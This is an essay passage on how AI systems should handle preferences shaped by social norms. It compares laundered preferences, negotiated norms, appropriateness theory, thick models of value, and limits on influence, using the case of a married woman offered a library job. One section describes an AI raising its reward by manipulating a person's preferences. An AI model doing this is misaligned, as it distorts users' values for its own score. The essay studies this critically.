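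Some philosophers and economists would correct preferences before using them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi proposed replacing the preferences people express with those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He would also exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill to one person can't require us to help them hurt another.

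Harsanyi needed the second correction because of how he combined people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain his 1955 theorem, which AI researchers sometimes use to justify adding up preferences. It assumes that each person and the system have preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

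$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued separately that everyone's preferences should have equal weight. Suppose Clara would gain 50 points from taking the job, and each of 300 neighbours would lose 0.2 points from seeing her take it. Their combined loss is 60, so the sum favours keeping her at home. If Harsanyi's filter for antisocial preferences removes all the neighbours' preferences, she should take the job. But some neighbours may sincerely worry about her children. The sum favours the job only if fewer than 250 neighbours pass the filter, so somebody has to judge their motives.

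Robert Goodin called this sort of correction "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He compares laundering, which removes some preferences before anyone counts them, with constitutional rights, which block certain results however many people want them. Goodin argues that laundering can respect people's own wishes, since a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. He also thinks people often launder their own preferences in public debate, where they must give reasons that others could accept. An audience can therefore improve what people ask for as well as distort it.

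The obvious objection to laundering is that it's paternalistic. If a developer decides that Clara's answer came from her upbringing and discards it, the developer's view of a good life replaces hers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) mainly objects that filters depend on standards that preferences can't supply. Someone must decide what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice unreliable. Filters also mainly exclude preferences, so once the developer has discarded Clara's answer, the assistant still has no guidance on what to put in her plan.

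### Serving informed individual preferences

Harsanyi's first correction is the basis of a familiar answer to Clara's case:

1. People usually know more about their own lives than anyone who might overrule them.
2. When they choose badly by their own standards, they often lack information or time to think.
3. Therefore an AI system should serve the preferences they would have if they were informed and had thought carefully.

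Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several ways to build this into a learner. It can assume that a person has fixed preferences and is gradually discovering them. It can estimate what the person would choose if their beliefs were correct, or model how they reason and predict what they would conclude with more thought. With any of these methods, Clara's assistant would consider the library's hours and pay and, if it had reliable figures, how her neighbours really feel.

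Some changes in preference don't come from learning facts. After two years at the library, Clara might be unable to imagine giving it up. After two years at home, she might feel that no job could matter as much as that time with her children. In either case she would understand the life she had lived well and the alternative poorly, so neither version of her would be better informed overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about preferences that change through drift, deliberate choice or adaptation to an oppressive environment. Averaging a person's preferences over time doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide how much weight to give her past and future selves.

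Nobody can check what Clara would want if she were fully informed, either. A developer who thinks women should work and one who thinks they should stay at home can each claim that she would agree with them if she knew more. It is safer for the assistant to give her the information and follow the answer she then gives. This would help if she had misjudged her neighbours, but it would help less if she knew all the facts and had learned as a child not to want a career.

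### Following norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead start from the AI system's job. People who disagree about how to live can still agree on how an assistant or a self-driving car should behave. The people affected by each kind of system should therefore negotiate norms for its role, and developers should train the system to follow them. Raters' judgments about what makes a good answer already act as such norms to some extent.

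The norms they suggest for a good assistant fit Clara's case fairly well. The assistant should not be too certain about what she wants, or claim to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It should help her make an informed choice, and let her values change without manipulating them. An assistant that followed these norms would probably mention the library job, answer her questions and drop the subject if she wasn't interested. But a careers service could reasonably suggest several jobs and ask what was putting her off, because its users have asked for help finding work.

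Under this approach, a developer doesn't have to rank every possible life for Clara or compare her gains with her neighbours' losses, as they would if they added up everyone's preferences. Companies with competing interests may also accept common rules more readily than a system designed to maximise the welfare of humanity. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference talk, defends a similar idea on the grounds that societies get people to cooperate through shared classifications of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, rather than by giving them all the same preferences. Societies develop these classifications through institutions that range from gossip to courts. The talk proposes training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and using juries to oversee them.

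But Clara's town classifies a married woman's job as unacceptable. Negotiated norms would help her only if the negotiation were fair, and a deal can benefit everyone while preserving an unfair starting point. Suppose Clara and her husband are agreeing on what a household assistant should do, and a good agreement would give them a total of 10 free hours a week. Without an agreement, he would have 6 free hours and she would have none, because she would do all the housework. If they split the gain of 4 hours equally, he gets 8 hours and she gets 2. Both have more free time than they would without an agreement, but if neither had started with an advantage, they would have had 5 hours each.

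Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this by requiring a fair starting position, or reasons that no one affected could reasonably reject. Clara could reasonably reject a rule that hid jobs from married women. But her neighbours might call it unreasonable to let a company's software undermine their way of life. The requirement rules out some agreements, but people will disagree about which ones.

If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would have agreed to. Where a system barely affects other people, each party can also run its own system. The researchers expect agreement on norms to be easier than agreement on how to rank every outcome. This is plausible for self-driving cars, since nearly everyone wants them to stop at red lights. An imagined agreement about women's work is much less reliable, because a developer would have to predict what Clara would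 accept using data from a town where women seldom complain.

### Following what a community treats as appropriate

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) goes further in giving up on preferences by modeling human choice without a utility function. In this model, a person behaves as if answering three questions, taken from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

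In the model, people answer these questions roughly as a language model continues a text. Something happens, and the person recalls relevant memories. A prediction network, trained by everything the person has heard and seen, uses these to answer the first two questions. It then completes the pattern by predicting what such a person would do, and the person does it. Formally, the action is a random draw from the network's predictions:

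$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t)$$

Here o<sub>t</sub> is what the person observes at time t, z<sub>t</sub> is everything they have brought to mind, and p is the prediction network. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sees an apple and a banana and chooses between them without scoring either. She is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana.

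In the model, people also infer their preferences from remembered behaviour, whereas preferences are usually thought to come first and guide behaviour. Someone who remembers many happy hours of listening to folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it. Clara may remember her mother and aunts at home, and her neighbours' remarks about the one woman who took a job. When the assistant asks about work, she says "I don't want a job" because that is what a woman like her would say. On this account, she isn't hiding a wish to work, and there may be no deeper preference for the assistant to discover.

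Leibo and colleagues accept that utility models can account for the same behaviour, but argue that theirs is simpler because nobody has to specify a reward and explain where it came from. Their model seems to simplify less than they suggest, because a researcher who drops the reward function has to specify the person's memories and training instead, and could choose them to fit almost any behaviour. If better pay persuaded Clara to apply, the researcher could explain her decision by assuming she had remembered a story about a woman who worked to support her family.

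Their advice about AI doesn't depend on this model being right. They think societies hold together despite deep disagreements about values because people have ways of settling conflicts, so they see no reason to search for a hidden goal that everyone shares. Instead, they would let communities adapt copies of a common base model to their own standards, partly by approving or disapproving of what their copy does. A comedy club and a nursery school could then have very different assistants. The base model's provider would remain responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards.

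One advantage is that people whose values differ from a developer's would have less reason to reject AI altogether. If a distant company released an assistant that urged every wife to find a job, Clara's town might ban it, and she would lose its help with everything else. But an assistant adapted to the town would probably learn that it is rude to raise the subject with a married woman, and would never mention the library to her.

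Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can be harmful or unjust, as it was in societies that accepted slavery. They cite a study in which women were asked more often than men to do unrewarding but necessary tasks, and also volunteered and agreed to do them more often. They add that people's sense of what is appropriate can lead them to hide their opposition to an authoritarian regime, much as fear for their reputation does in Kuran's model.

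An assistant could make such a norm harder to change. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's convention. In a town of 100 people, that would be 25 dissenters. If each person also had an assistant that repeated the old convention, and people gave it as much weight as a neighbour, the town would need 50 dissenters. Real people may give an assistant much less weight than that, but the effect would still work against anyone trying to change the norm.

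Competition between communities is a partial remedy, because people can leave a community whose rules they dislike. Leibo and colleagues concede that leaving may be too hard for people with close ties to the other members. Clara can't easily leave her children's grandparents, though she could use her phone to reach an assistant from outside the town. That would help her if she already wanted to look for work, but not if she had never considered it.

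### Making values explicit and changing institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that developers need to align institutions as well as AI systems, because a system that serves its operator perfectly can still harm people if the operator's goals are bad. The "stack" is the series of institutions between a person and the wider economy. For example, a recommendation system records a user's wish to feel close to friends as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Investors can't tell from that revenue whether the user feels close to friends.

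Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how each level represents what people want. A preference ranking can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a response to social pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" allow more detail, but they don't specify what helpfulness consists of or what to do when it conflicts with honesty. Edelman and colleagues instead propose a thick model of value, which records why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values and to shared practices. The model limits what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

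To set these limits, such a model could accept only things that someone considers part of living well, which would exclude money wanted only as a means to something else. It could require evidence that a community actually practises a norm, or test whether a value remains useful across different people and situations. It could also test whether one value improves on another, for instance by correcting an omission in it.

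The paper's main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants begin with a slogan or a verdict, but the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when responding. They may mention whether she could talk to a trusted mentor or how the choice relates to her own faith. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser in that situation. These judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that participants collectively consider wisest.

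In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for a subject that sharply divides Americans. But the figure measures whether people accepted the process, and a process can seem fair without producing good advice. The method also does not cover how to use the winning values to write or choose a reply.

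An interview of this kind could help Clara. She might say that a mother's place is at home, then explain that she wants to be there when her children come back from school. A job that ended at two o'clock would fit that value. Or she might say that she wants her neighbours to think well of her. The interviewer could exclude this as social pressure or keep it as a sincere wish to belong. A thick model needs a rule for such cases, and people in her town would probably choose a different rule from people in a large city.

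The graph would have the same difficulty. If most participants from the town thought that a woman grows wiser by giving up ambition for devotion to her family, the method would rank devotion higher. Edelman and colleagues observe that social pressure affects how people express their values, and they want to reduce its influence with structured questions. Such questions may well remove slogans, but they can't remove beliefs that people learned from the same community and now sincerely hold.

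The case for changing institutions is stronger, because it doesn't depend on guessing what Clara wants. If the library offered school hours and the town had a nursery, the assistant could learn more about what she wanted from her answer. Edelman and colleagues suggest, for example, that intermediaries could negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay AI companies according to how much the companies helped each customer, judged by that customer's own values. The company behind Clara's assistant would then have less reason to keep her scrolling. Somebody would still have to measure how much the assistant had helped her, which is difficult when it may have influenced the values she uses to judge it.

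### Who decides when a norm is oppressive

All four answers need a way to decide which influences to resist. An assistant that informs Clara has to choose which facts to show her, and one that follows norms needs a reason to reject the town's norms. Many communities have criticised their own rules, but a developer who overrides the town is relying on an outside standard, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

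Choosing who sets the standard is hard even if everyone accepts that the people affected should do it. In a vote of the whole town, Clara's neighbours would outnumber her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes consult those most directly affected, or give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. But one woman might object strongly to an assistant that hides jobs from her, while another might object strongly to one that suggests them, because she fears her husband will expect her to earn money as well as do all the housework. Both are directly affected, and people's comparisons between replies don't show whose objection is stronger.

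An assistant can decide whether to mention a job to Clara without settling the larger question of whether she should work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she would want the job if she heard about it. Missing a job she wanted would be a loss of 20 points, and an unwanted mention would be a loss of 1 point from irritation. Saying nothing then has an expected loss of 4 points (0.2 × 20), while mentioning the job once has an expected loss of 0.8 (0.8 × 1). With these values, the assistant should mention the job unless the chance that she would want it is below about 5%.

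The calculation would change if her husband read her messages and the suggestion started a row that left her 10 points worse off. It would also change if the assistant kept asking, because the irritation would add up. These numbers are invented, and someone has to choose the real ones. Still, people with very different views about women's work could accept a rule that the assistant should mention relevant options once, in private, and then respect the answer.

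### When the system changes what people want

An assistant that talks to Clara every day may influence her as much as her neighbours do. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to analyse this. Researchers usually model an AI system's decisions as a Markov decision process, in which the system's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards from a fixed function. In a dynamic-reward version, the person's preferences can change too:

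$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here, s is the state of the world, θ (theta) is the person's current preferences, and a is the system's action. The function T gives the probability of each combination of next state and next preferences. The reward for the same event can depend on θ, so a system can raise its reward by changing either the world or the person's preferences.

Suppose Clara could come to prefer either home life or paid work. If she prefers home life, staying at home is worth 8 points to her and having a job is worth 3. If she prefers paid work, staying at home is worth 2 and having a job is worth 9. Jobs are scarce, so she has a 30% chance of finding one if she looks. The assistant can encourage her either to be content at home or to want a job and look for one.

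| What the assistant encourages | Value if she prefers home life | Value if she prefers paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment at home | 8 | 2 |
| Looking for a job | 6.5 | 4.1 |

A system that maximises Clara's satisfaction at the time will encourage contentment with home life, because a woman who wants to be at home gets 8 points, while one who wants to work gets only 4.1 on average. The system would change Clara's preferences as the fox changed his own. Encouraging contentment is better if judged by a preference for home life, but worse if judged by a preference for work. Asking her afterwards wouldn't settle the matter, because she would approve of whichever course of action the system had taken.

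Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods may encourage this kind of questionable influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that the methods differ in which of a person's preferences they favour. Imitating someone's past behaviour favours their earlier preferences, while RLHF favours the judgment they make after the interaction. Recommendation systems tend to favour whatever engages the person at the time.

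Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which an AI system acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. If doing nothing leaves Clara content at home, it scores 8 by the first set of preferences and 2 by the second. Encouraging her to look for work scores only 6.5 by the first set, so the rule excludes it. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following such a rule would often do nothing. In Clara's case, doing nothing would leave the town's influence in place.

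Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so developers should set limits on how they do it. They propose five constraints:

- *Inner coherence:* the system should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement:* the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence:* the system should not move someone's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
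- *Epistemic integrity:* it should not make factual errors behind a person's preferences worse, and may help to correct them.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third constraint is the most precise. At each time t, it measures the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline, such as having no system. If Δ(t) is that distance, the system must satisfy

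$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

where B is a total allowance and δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance permitted at any time. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how quickly preferences change. As written, it limits how far they can end up from the baseline, so the system could still move someone the whole permitted distance in one step.

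The total also penalises a lasting change of mind more than a brief manipulation. Suppose one honest remark about the library permanently raises Clara's interest in work by one point on a 10-point scale. If the system measures the distance monthly, that remark uses 12 points of its allowance in a year, even if the assistant never mentions the subject again. A manipulation that changed her interest by three points for one month would use only 3. Limiting new influence in each period would avoid this.

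The constraints can also conflict. Correcting Clara's mistaken belief about her neighbours would improve her knowledge, but it might change her preferences by more than the third constraint allows. If the baseline is her life without the assistant, the limit applies to the assistant's influence on her but not to the town's. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They allow for other baselines, such as a human tutor for an educational system, but someone would have to choose one for Clara.

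### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested parts of these proposals, mostly ways of finding out what people can agree on. Moral Graph Elicitation is one example, and Leibo and colleagues describe two others. In the first of these, people in an economic game voted on ways to redistribute money. Researchers trained a model to predict the votes and used it to design a new policy, which won a majority among new participants. In the second, a language model drafted statements meant to capture a group's shared position and revised them in response to members' criticisms.

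These results suggest that AI can help people negotiate norms. They don't show how to make the starting positions fair, which is the main difficulty for Clara. Simulated agents can also learn shared rules from one another's behaviour, but the simulations had no way to identify an oppressive rule.

The larger proposals remain mostly conceptual. Leibo and colleagues offer a theory but leave important details of how people learn in their model to future experiments. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", and Kanwal and Tran criticise full-stack alignment for not explaining how to train a system to achieve it. Kanwal and Tran's own proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experiments, and it does not specify how to measure people's preferences or how strict each limit should be. They cite evidence that technology can influence people on a large scale,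 including a Facebook experiment in which changing what 689,003 users saw slightly altered the emotions they expressed, but that is a much smaller effect than changing whether someone wants a career.

In a more direct test, researchers could recruit women who say they don't want paid work and randomly give each woman one of three versions of an assistant. The first would never mention paid work, the second would describe suitable jobs once, and the third would follow norms that local women had negotiated. The researchers would have to make sure that taking part didn't put anyone at risk at home. A year later, they could ask each woman in private which jobs she knew about, what she had chosen and whether she would want the same assistant again. Her knowledge of the jobs would be the easiest result to interpret, because she might want the same assistant again even if it had taught her to expect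 little.
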